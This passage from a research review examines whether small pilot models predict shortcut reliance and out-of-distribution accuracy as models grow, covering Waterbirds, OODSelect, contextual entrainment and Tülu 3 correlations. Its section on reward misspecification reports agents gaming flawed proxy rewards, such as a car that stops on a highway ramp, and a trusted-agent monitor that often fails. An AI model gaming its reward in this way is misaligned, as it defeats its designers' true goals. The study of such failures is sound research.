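total loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity

A classifier's gradient shows which features would most change its answer. Similarity measures how closely the gradients of each pair of classifiers align on each training image. With 24,000 classifiers, it became much clearer that out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell.

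An invented example shows how combining networks can hide such a decline. Suppose three networks each reach ID accuracies of 97.0%, 97.2% and 97.4% at successive points in training, while their OOD accuracies change as follows:

| | 97.0% ID | 97.2% ID | 97.4% ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| Network B | 72% | 70% | 68% |
| Network C | 62% | 60% | 58% |

Within each network, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is −1. Across all nine points it is only −0.20, because the differences between networks are much larger than the changes during training. Plotting only the last checkpoint of each network would give a vertical line and show no trade-off.

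When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers retrained for ten passes and combined all ten networks in one plot, the falling trends in their own data became a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues had reported a similar line in an earlier survey that found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Adding more network designs may not help reveal the trade-off, because different designs often learn similar features.

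The diversity penalty produces classifiers that developers would not normally train, but Teney and colleagues also used ordinary training and simple variants of it on other datasets. They used ten random starts, plotted the model after every pass through the training data, and found falling trends, to different extents, on four of five datasets. On Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv, a dataset of research papers, the checkpoints with the highest ID accuracy did not have the highest OOD accuracy. A developer who saves only each pilot's best ID checkpoint would therefore discard the evidence of a trade-off.

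They also found falling trends in published results for three sentence-inference tests with severe shifts. Their question-answering tests had milder shifts and showed rising trends. This fits the idea that the trend depends on how strongly the shift affects the shortcut, but the two groups of tests also differ in task.

### Curved trends under a strong shortcut

A more direct test is to change the shortcut's strength and see how this affects the trend. Liang and colleagues did this after comparing six image datasets. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 500 networks, one for each combination of five designs, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Three datasets contained a shortcut. In one, 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs were outdoors. The other three contained an underrepresented type of image, such as cartoons, that was not linked to any class.

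The training data had a majority group and a minority group, and the OOD test contained equal numbers from each. With a 90% majority, the accuracies are

ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

If majority accuracy rises by 1 point, OOD accuracy falls when minority accuracy drops by more than 1 point, but ID accuracy still rises unless minority accuracy drops by 9 points or more. A model can therefore become much worse on the minority group while its ID accuracy improves.

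When Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the shortcut datasets produced a crescent, which they call a moon shape. Over part of the range, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose, but past a turning point both rose together. The probit transform straightened the trends for the datasets without a shortcut, but those for the three shortcut datasets remained curved. Pilot models from one side of the turning point would give a misleading forecast for a model on the other side.

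The crescent appeared with every network design and training length. On one dataset, it also appeared in networks trained from scratch, and on another it persisted with training methods meant to reduce shortcut reliance.

The controlled experiment used four CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, birds, cars and horses. The networks had to decide whether each image showed something that moves by air or by land. The shortcut was whether it showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 for each answer, 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The training sets differed only in how strongly the shortcut matched the answer, and the test images were fixed. The stronger the match, the more the trend curved. This is good evidence that the shortcut caused the curve, since the amount of data and the balance of answers stayed the same.

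Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. It gives the difference in accuracy between the two groups as

gap = [P(Y=1)P(Y=0) / P(Z=1)P(Z=0)] × |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − TNR|

Here Y is the correct answer, and Z is 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority. π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the positive and negative classes that belong to the majority group, and TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on those classes. Suppose the classes are equally common, π₁ is 90% and π₀ is 30%, so the majority group makes up 60% of the data. A model with 95% accuracy on the positive class and 75% on the negative class would have a 12.5-point accuracy gap between the groups.

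However, the proof assumes that once the class is known, the image gives no further information about the group, so a photo of a cat would not show whether the cat was indoors. The formula therefore describes a model that favors one class and does better in the group where that class is common, not a model that uses the background. The evidence for a shortcut effect comes from the experiments.

Liang and colleagues also compared accuracy with agreement for 500 random pairs of networks. On the datasets without a shortcut, the two trends nearly coincided. On the shortcut datasets, agreement formed a separate crescent above accuracy.

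Longer training could in principle remove the crescent. In a simulation, fully trained models reached almost 100% accuracy on both groups, so the crescent disappeared. On the real datasets, the crescent remained even though most networks had stopped improving after ten passes through the training data.

### Noisy labels that reverse the line

When the training data contain a shortcut, wrong labels can change the trend between ID and OOD accuracy from rising to falling. *Accuracy on the wrong line* first tested this with networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 5. The researchers gave some digits the wrong label, then colored the digits so that color partly predicted the label. They trained small networks until each made no errors on the training set. The OOD digits had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also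 had higher OOD accuracy at the two lower rates of wrong labels, but lower OOD accuracy at the two higher rates.

The second experiment used FMoW satellite images, with an added link between geographic region and label in all three cases below. The researchers fine-tuned more than 400 networks, varying their design, width, learning rate and weight decay. The noisy version used a noise probability of 0.5.

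| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rising |
| Noisy | No | Rising, but weaker |
| Noisy | Yes | Falling |

The shortcut therefore did not reverse this line without noisy labels, and the researchers report evidence that noise alone was not enough either. But the falling trends on Waterbirds suggest that other datasets do not need added label noise for this reversal.

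Networks in the middle row either stopped training early, had stronger regularization (penalties that limit how closely a network fits its training data) or were narrower. This matters for extrapolation because small pilots may be unable to memorize wrong labels that a large model can, in which case the pilots would lie on a rising line and the large model on a falling one. The experiment did not separate width from the other two causes, so it does not show that size alone reverses the trend. A developer can still check for this problem by measuring how many wrong labels each pilot has memorized.

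The theory in *Accuracy on the wrong line* explains why memorization could do this. Useful features cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits the label must rely on irrelevant details. Those details may do little harm on ID data, but a shift can change them. For a linear classifier, the proof requires three conditions:

- **Sensitivity:** the classifier uses k irrelevant features, and the size of its weight on each one is between τ and M.
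- **Misalignment:** on average, the shift pushes these features against the classifier's weights, with strength at least γ.
- **Small margins:** the classifier's scores for the examples it places in the positive class are no more than τγk above the decision boundary.

If the shift changes each feature independently, with a spread governed by σ, the probability that it flips such an answer is at least

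1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

C is the largest of those scores. Suppose τ and M are both 0.1, γ and σ are both 1, and C is 5. The shift then flips the answer at least 57% of the time with 60 irrelevant features, and more than 99.99% of the time with 100.

More training data can make the problem worse, because the same noise rate produces more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, adding data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, had found that extra data of the same kind raised ID and OOD accuracy together. Pilots trained on less data are therefore a safe guide only if the full dataset does not lead the large model to memorize many more wrong labels.

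### Searching existing tests for a falling trend

In the satellite and digit experiments, the researchers added the shortcut themselves. Most established benchmarks have no known shortcut to check, and their overall lines usually rise. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to search such benchmarks for examples that better ID models get wrong. It works as follows:

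1. Train many different models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record whether each model answers each OOD example correctly.
3. Divide the models at random, with 60% for selection, 20% for tuning the search and 20% for the final test.
4. Give each OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate every selection model's accuracy on the weighted examples.
5. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy as negative as possible, while keeping the total weight close to the desired number of examples, S.
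6. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples using the final test models.

Step 5 minimizes

correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − sum of weights)²

where both accuracies are on the probit scale and λ controls the penalty for missing the desired size.

The table shows the largest subset for which the researchers report a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower). It also gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

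| OOD test | Correlation on all examples | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
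| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Chest X-rays provide the strongest case. The models were trained to detect abnormal findings on four collections of X-rays, and the OOD images came from a fifth. Salaudeen and colleagues' main results give a correlation of 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images, about three quarters of the total. Their fuller results give the weaker figure in the table. With 50,000 images, the correlation was −0.83 and the rank correlation was −0.87, so a few unusual models did not cause the reversal.

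The evidence from Terra Incognita is more mixed. The correlation was −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs, but the rank correlation was only −0.22. On PACS, just 6% to 8% of the sketches produced a negative correlation, and the rank correlation for 250 sketches was positive. So the reversals on PACS and at hospital 5 depend on how one measures the trend.

OODSelect does not identify the shortcut. "Pleural other", a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. The share of X-rays with no abnormal finding was almost the same, at 39% and 38%. In Terra Incognita, the search tended to leave out photographs like those in the training set, such as centered bobcats in daylight, and to select hidden animals and infrared images. AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of what the selected images had in common.

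### Could an optimizer always find such a subset?

A search through thousands of examples might find a falling trend by chance. Testing the chosen examples on separate models largely rules this out, because chance patterns in one group of models should not recur in another. The two groups could still share design quirks. When Salaudeen and colleagues used different families of networks for selection and testing, the X-ray trend weakened but stayed negative.

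The search also cannot succeed on every dataset. If stronger models correctly answered every example that weaker models did, no subset could show accuracy falling as models get stronger. The search has limits on real data too, since it found only a small and uncertain reversal on PACS.

Random subsets kept the rising trend. The correlation was 0.86 for 5,000 randomly chosen X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the 5,000 that OODSelect chose, so small size does not explain the reversal in the OODSelect subset. Subsets of the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, also often gave positive correlations.

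The third control used the examples that models most often got wrong, to rule out general difficulty and wrong labels as causes of the reversals. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the correlation was near zero. It was exactly zero for the 1,000 hardest X-rays, probably because every model got all of them wrong, in which case the result is uninformative about the trend. For the 7,500 hardest, it was −0.44. At hospital 5 in Camelyon17, the rank correlation was −0.74 for the 2,500 hardest slides and 0.26 for OODSelect's subset of the same size. Difficulty or wrong labels could therefore explain some of the reversals, especially at that hospital.

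Vision-language models provide some evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause. These models were not trained on the ID data, and they had correlations of at least 0.62 on the selected examples from the five image datasets. If most of the labels were wrong, better models should have scored lower on these examples too. The researchers warn that this result does not show that vision-language models are robust to shortcuts, because they had not learned from the same training data.

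A large subset does not mean that better models do worse on most of its examples. For example, suppose a weak model and a strong model answer 100 questions:

| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only the strong model right | 25 |
| Only the weak model right | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

The strong model scores 85% and the weak one 65%. Removing the 25 questions that only the strong model got right leaves 75, on which the strong model scores 80% and the weak one 87%. The weak model therefore scores higher on three quarters of the test, although it beat the strong model on only five questions. Similarly, the X-ray result is good evidence that some images consistently mislead models with higher ID accuracy, but it does not show that three quarters of the images do.

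Running OODSelect on a dataset with a known shortcut would help show what it detects. On Waterbirds, for example, it should mostly select birds on the "wrong" background. The method needs labeled OOD data and a large pool of models. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 to 4,200 models for each dataset, so a developer could probably use it only with small pilot models.

### Whether one OOD test can stand in for another

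*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* found no consistent tendency to use shortcuts across tests of language models, so a developer may not be able to apply the result of one test to others. The researchers fine-tuned OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, OLMo2 models with 7 to 32 billion, and a 3-billion-parameter SmolLM model on 128 examples from one of two sentence-inference datasets, MNLI or SNLI. They then tested checkpoints on seven other datasets.

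To control for in-distribution accuracy, the study compared the checkpoints' effective robustness on each pair of tests, measuring it relative to a smooth curve instead of a straight line.

Two of the tests, HANS and PAWS, are especially relevant to the shared-word shortcut. HANS contains sentence pairs on which simple rules fail, and PAWS contains misleading paraphrases made by rearranging words. The table gives the correlation between effective robustness on the two tests.

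| Model | Fine-tuned on MNLI | Fine-tuned on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| OPT 13B | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| OPT 30B | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| OLMo2 32B | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The link strengthened with size in OPT models fine-tuned on MNLI, but in OLMo2 models fine-tuned on the same data, it went from negative to positive and back to negative. Across all pairs of tests, the researchers found no general strengthening with size. SmolLM had stronger positive links on average than the smallest OPT model, which the researchers interpret as more stable generalization in newer models.

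These correlations are uncertain because each setting had only three training runs. Some models also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the OPT models scored 52% to 59% on HANS and 46% to 49% on PAWS. Some changes of sign may therefore be noise. The correlations also compare checkpoints of one model during fine-tuning, so they do not show whether two tests would follow similar trends across a model family.

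Accuracy also differed widely between tests. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but only 49.7% on PAWS. A developer who tested it only on MNLI would have missed the failure on PAWS.

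## Experiments that vary only model size

When researchers make a model larger but keep its data and training method fixed, shortcut reliance can rise, fall or stay about the same. These experiments are better evidence about size than comparisons of assorted models, which usually differ in data and design too. But training settings that suit one size may not suit another, especially among small models, so the effects of poor tuning can be mistaken for effects of size.

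### When larger networks memorize the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models had lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of portraits in which sex is a cue for hair color. For CelebA, they trained small ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network.

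The models were trained with reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 training images of a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86, and all four groups have the same total weight.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
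| CelebA | Wide networks that fit all the training data | 100% | Falls below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Larger models that fit all the training data | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so testing only average accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The Waterbirds model with 90 features had the best worst-group accuracy of any size, so a developer whose pilots stopped there would not have seen the decline at larger sizes.

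Sagawa and colleagues attribute the decline to larger models' greater capacity to memorize training images. With reweighting, a classifier that uses only the background gets half of the weighted training data wrong. A small model can reduce those errors only by learning to recognize the bird. A large model can use the background for most images and memorize the exceptions by their incidental details. Once it fits every training image, the example weights no longer affect which solution it reaches.

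The researchers suggest that training favors the solution that requires the least memorization. In their synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, the shortcut is right 90% of the time, so a model that uses it has to memorize about 300 examples. The core features are noisy, and even the best classifier that uses them alone gets about 16% wrong, which would leave about 480 to memorize. If the shortcut were right only half the time, it would leave 1,500 examples to memorize, and using the core features would then require less memorization.

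The simulations fit this account. With the 90% shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while the largest models leveled off at about 45%. When the shortcut was right half the time, large models did better than all the small ones. Large models also did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise.

They proved a version of the result for a linear classifier with one core feature, one shortcut and many noise features that it can use to memorize examples. Without a penalty on large weights, training leads to the classifier that fits all the data with the smallest total squared weight, ‖w‖². The proof compares two ways of fitting the data:

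using only the shortcut: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ × (number of exceptions) / σ²

using only the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ × (number of training examples) / σ²

Here σ² measures the strength of the noise features, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut solution has smaller weights. The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and that the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. Under these assumptions, worst-group accuracy is at most one third with enough noise features, but can be above three quarters without them. Exceptions are far more common in Waterbirds, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible but not how strong it is in real datasets.

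The trend reversed when Sagawa and colleagues removed training examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then had better average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a large network trained on this small balanced set reached 84.9% on its worst group, compared with 74.4% for the small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

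### What later experiments changed

Reweighting requires someone to label the shortcut in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined this ordinary training more closely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of the language model BERT, and trained each network from both random and pretrained weights.

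Worst-group error did not increase with network size in any of these settings. It fell with size for pretrained networks on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a sentence-inference dataset in which negation is a cue for contradiction. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer ResNet had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Size made little difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch.

The gains therefore seem to depend on pretraining. A larger network may learn to recognize birds better during pretraining and so rely less on the background later. The experiment did not separate this benefit from the effect of having more parameters during training on the bird task.

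LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the benefit of larger pretrained models also depends on how developers balance the classes. CelebA has 5.71 times as many non-blond people as blond people, and Waterbirds has 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Developers can correct these imbalances without labeling the shortcut by showing the model the smaller class more often, giving that class more weight, or discarding examples from the larger class.

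With the first two methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs on CelebA and on a dataset of online comments, probably because the networks trained on the few exceptions in the smaller class so often that they memorized them. Discarding examples worked better on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the landbirds photographed on water. Larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable balancing method.

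| Training method | Effect of a larger model on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reweighting by group until the model fits all the data | Falls on CelebA and Waterbirds |
| Equal groups after discarding data | Rises on CelebA and Waterbirds |
| Ordinary training from random weights | Little change |
| Ordinary training from pretrained weights | Rises on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, little change on CelebA |
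| Pretrained weights and suitable class balancing | Generally rises |

A size trend measured with one training method is a poor guide to the trend under another, even on the same dataset. A developer who plans to fine-tune a large pretrained model with class balancing should train the small pilot models the same way.

### Copying from context in language models

Language models tend to favor words that have already appeared in their input, even irrelevant ones. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how this tendency, called contextual entrainment, changes with model size. Repetition is a useful cue in ordinary text because a word that has appeared once often appears again, but it can mislead when the earlier word is irrelevant. For example, seeing "telescope" earlier in the input can make a model more likely to complete "The capital of Germany is" with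 "telescope".

The researchers put a short text before each of many factual questions and measured its pull on a wrong answer that it contained:

pull = score of the wrong answer with the text − score without the text

The score is the model's logit, the number that it calculates for each possible next word before converting the numbers into probabilities. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion. For each kind of text, they fitted the formula

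pull = a × N^b

where N is the number of parameters. A negative exponent b means that the pull weakens as models grow. The table gives b and R² for each fit.

| Text before the question about Germany | Cerebras-GPT: b, R² | Pythia: b, R² |
|---|---|---|
| False statement: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330, 0.926 | −0.258, 0.998 |
| Related statement: "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.135, 0.977 | −0.089, 0.836 |
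| Irrelevant statement: "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.091, 0.879 | +0.078, 0.938 |
| Random word: "Telescope." | +0.217, 0.905 | +0.156, 0.916 |

All eight 95% confidence intervals for b exclude zero. By the Cerebras-GPT formulas, a model ten times as large has 53% less pull from false statements and 65% more from random words. A developer who measured only one kind of copying and assumed the other followed the same trend would predict the wrong direction for the other.

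The good fits do not guarantee good forecasts. The next table shows how well the formula predicts the largest model in each family when it is fitted only to the smaller ones, using the pulls that Kukreja and colleagues published.

| Family | Models in the fit | False statements: forecast, actual | Random words: forecast, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 111 million to 2.7 billion | 1.56, 2.30 | 2.23, 1.97 |
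| Pythia | 410 million to 2.8 billion | 2.04, 2.06 | 2.68, 2.78 |

The Pythia forecasts are close. In Cerebras-GPT, the pull of false statements dropped from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters, then hardly changed. The Cerebras-GPT forecast is about a third too low because it extends the steep early decline. The pull of random words also rose much more slowly above 2.7 billion parameters.

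Random words had a stronger pull on larger models, but this does not mean that larger models gave those words as answers more often. With the random word in the input, the correct answer outscored it by 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and by 8.24 in the largest. The lead grew because the larger model was also much better at predicting the correct answer.

False statements misled small models more. After reading one, the smallest model scored the false answer 5.53 higher than the correct one on average, while the largest scored the correct answer 1.03 higher. The decline in pull, meaning how much the statement raises the false answer's score, somewhat overstates the improvement, because the largest model already scored the false answers higher without the statement (6.19, compared with 3.65 for the smallest). With the statement, the false answers still scored lower in the largest model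 (8.49) than in the smallest (13.35).

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the input and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned. The second ability would help a model resist a false claim about Germany but not a word that makes no claim. They did not look inside the models to check this explanation. Both model families were trained on the Pile, so their similar results do not show that the same exponents would hold for other training data.

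### Comparing training data with small models

A developer may not need to forecast a large model's exact shortcut reliance if small pilot models can show which training data would be better. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models alike. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four came from methods for choosing useful text. They compared each small model's losses on six tests with those of a 760-million-parameter model trained on the same data.

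The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated highly with those of the large model. The small models used 175 times less compute, because they had about 13 times fewer parameters and trained on correspondingly less text. Models of 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute, still tracked the large model on four tests but tracked it less closely on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA.

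Small models were sometimes informative even when they could not do the task. On two tests of common sense, some small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated highly with the large model's losses across datasets. Loss can improve while accuracy stays at chance, so developers who run shortcut tests could record the probability a model gives each answer as well as whether the model was right.

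However, even when the correlation is high, a change of data can have a larger effect at one size than at the other. Suppose a pilot trained on each of three datasets scores 20%, 30% and 40% on a conflict test, and a large model trained on the same datasets scores 60%, 62% and 64%. The correlation is perfect, but the large model gains only a fifth as much. The pilot would help a developer choose a dataset but not decide whether the improvement is worth its cost.

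Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data worked much better than random data whatever the small model's size, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Small models used to select individual training examples may therefore need to be larger than those used to compare whole datasets.

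None of these tests measured shortcut reliance, and average loss can hide changes on rare exceptions. Reweighting the training data so that the exceptions counted more helped small models, but not a model large enough to memorize them. Pilot runs on small models could therefore lead researchers to choose reweighting for a large model that would not benefit from it.

### Correlations that survive at every size

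In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared learned correlations across much larger models, the Tülu 3 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Tülu 3's developers post-trained Llama 3.1 models, meaning they trained models of general text further to turn them into assistants. They used the same examples for all three sizes in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages were similar.

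The examples used to train Tülu 3 contained correlations that its developers had not intended to teach. For instance, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds with code when someone uses formal language to ask about a topic other than coding.

To compare sizes, Murray and colleagues added a cue to ordinary prompts and calculated

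effect = share of responses with the behavior after adding the cue − share before

They tested three correlations:

- questions in Malay or Indonesian led to shorter answers
- the phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without an introduction
- a backstory in a math problem led to a particular style of solution

All three models had learned each correlation. The 8-billion-parameter model followed them most consistently, but the effects varied in strength with no obvious pattern by size. Finding a correlation in the smallest model was therefore a good warning that a model 50 times larger would also learn it, but was not enough to predict how strongly the larger model would rely on it.

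Three sizes and three behaviors are too few to rule out a weak trend. Differences in later training could also hide one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on preferred answers and then reinforcement learning strengthened some correlations and weakened others, without a clear pattern. Comparing the models immediately after supervised fine-tuning would isolate the effect of size better than comparing their final versions.

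Changing the data had a clearer effect. Tülu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject false questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", but it then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers reduced these false denials in newly trained models by removing examples of rejected questions or adding examples of correctly answered ones. This suggests that a developer who finds a shortcut in a pilot should fix the data rather than expect the shortcut to disappear in a larger model.

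### Rare tasks and rare exceptions

Larger models might overcome a shortcut if they learned more from the few examples that contradict it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of why large models learn rare tasks that small models do not, even when the small models have enough parameters to do them.

Their theory describes a network that learns several tasks, each with its own set of features. The value of learning feature j of task k is

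utility = π_k × λ_{k,j}

where π_k is how often the task appears and λ_{k,j} is how much the feature contributes to it. A network with room for N features does best by learning the N with the highest utilities.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and the features of each task contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01. Nine of the common task's features have higher utilities, the ninth being 0.99/81, or about 0.012. The network therefore learns nothing about the rare task unless it has room for ten features, however long it trains. If the rare task makes up 5% of the data, room for five features is enough.

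The theory also explains how the rare feature survives during training. In a small network, each batch of common examples changes the parameters and erases what the network has just learned about the rare task. A larger network can learn the common tasks so well that further common examples cause only small parameter changes, so the rare feature stays intact until the next rare example arrives. In simulations, the researchers kept the total number of rare examples fixed but grouped them into widely separated batches. Small networks learned from each batch and then forgot, while larger ones retained more and built on it.

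Huang and colleagues trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text that included artificial tasks, such as comparing symbols that had a hidden order. Larger models learned the tasks from rarer examples and also solved examples that were not in the training data, so they had not just memorized the answers. Training on other text interfered with the comparison task in a 20-million-parameter model but hardly at all in a 1-billion-parameter one.

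Larger models may also learn better from rare exceptions to a shortcut, although this is an inference rather than a result of these experiments. Because exceptions are rare, a network can lose what it learned from one, such as a waterbird on land, as it trains on later images of waterbirds on water. A larger network should retain more of what it learned.

But the artificial tasks used their own symbols, so a model could learn them without changing how it handled other text. A waterbird on land, by contrast, looks much like the other training images, but its background predicts the wrong label. Retaining the image could help the network learn to recognize waterbirds or let it memorize that one photograph, as the large models seem to have done in the reweighting experiments. A direct test would vary both model size and the frequency of exceptions, then measure accuracy on new exceptions.

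### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. Designers often have to use a proxy reward that is easier to measure than the true reward, which represents what they want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens as agents become more capable. They trained agents with nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

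| Setting | Flawed proxies | True reward fell as agents grew | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Response to COVID | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. Small agents slowed the other cars slightly and merged. Larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but meant the agent's own car never finished its journey. The strategy changed at a certain agent size, so a trend fitted to the smaller agents would not have predicted the drop in true reward.

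In several tasks, the true reward fell even though it was positively correlated with the proxy reward across the situations that an agent encountered. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training, which suggests that training led agents toward situations where the two rewards differed.

Training time and precision of control also affected true reward. In Riverraid, more training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger agents did not show a decline with the same kind of proxy. In a traffic task, agents with more precise control of their acceleration got about the same proxy reward but less true reward. Pilot runs can therefore be misleading if their agents train for less time or have coarser controls than the final agent, even with the same number of parameters.

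Pan and colleagues also tried using a small, trusted agent to detect bad behavior in other agents. They compared how likely the trusted agent and the agent being tested were to take each action in the same situation. No method worked well on every task. One method, which compared average differences, scored 88.9% at separating good from bad agents in a traffic task but only 45.2% in the COVID task, where chance is 50%.

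These failures differ from ordinary shortcut reliance because the reward was already wrong during training, so staying on the ramp was the better strategy for the proxy. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that agents trained on this version often went to the end of the level and missed the coin when it was somewhere else.

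Varying the coin's position more in training reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. These experiments did not vary the size of the agent. A search for experiments comparing agents of different sizes on CoinRun or similar games found none, so there is no size trend to extrapolate for this kind of failure. The traffic results are a poor substitute, because going to the end of the level earned no more reward in training than going to the coin.

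### Why the directions differ

A larger model can usually reduce its training loss or increase its training reward further than a smaller one. The effect on shortcut reliance depends on whether the best way to improve is to use the shortcut more, use it less or work around its exceptions.

When exceptions to the shortcut count heavily in the loss and the model cannot memorize them, it reduces the loss mainly by learning the core feature, and extra capacity can help it do so. Once the model can memorize the exceptions, it can reach the same training loss while keeping the shortcut. Results could therefore improve with size among small models and worsen among larger ones, as on Waterbirds with reweighting. Discarding data until the groups are equal in size removes the shortcut's advantage, so extra capacity goes toward better use of the core feature.

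When a reward is flawed, the unwanted behavior improves the training score, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. The Tülu 3 correlations may instead persist because the fine-tuning data contain few examples that contradict them, so a model of any size gains little by ignoring them.

Knowledge learned in earlier training also affects shortcut reliance. Pretraining can make the core feature easier to use, and knowledge about Germany can counteract a false statement about its capital. This knowledge tends to grow with model size, but it does not counteract every cue equally, so reliance on one cue can fall while reliance on another rises in the same models. Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task, therefore does not show that they rely more on shortcuts in general.

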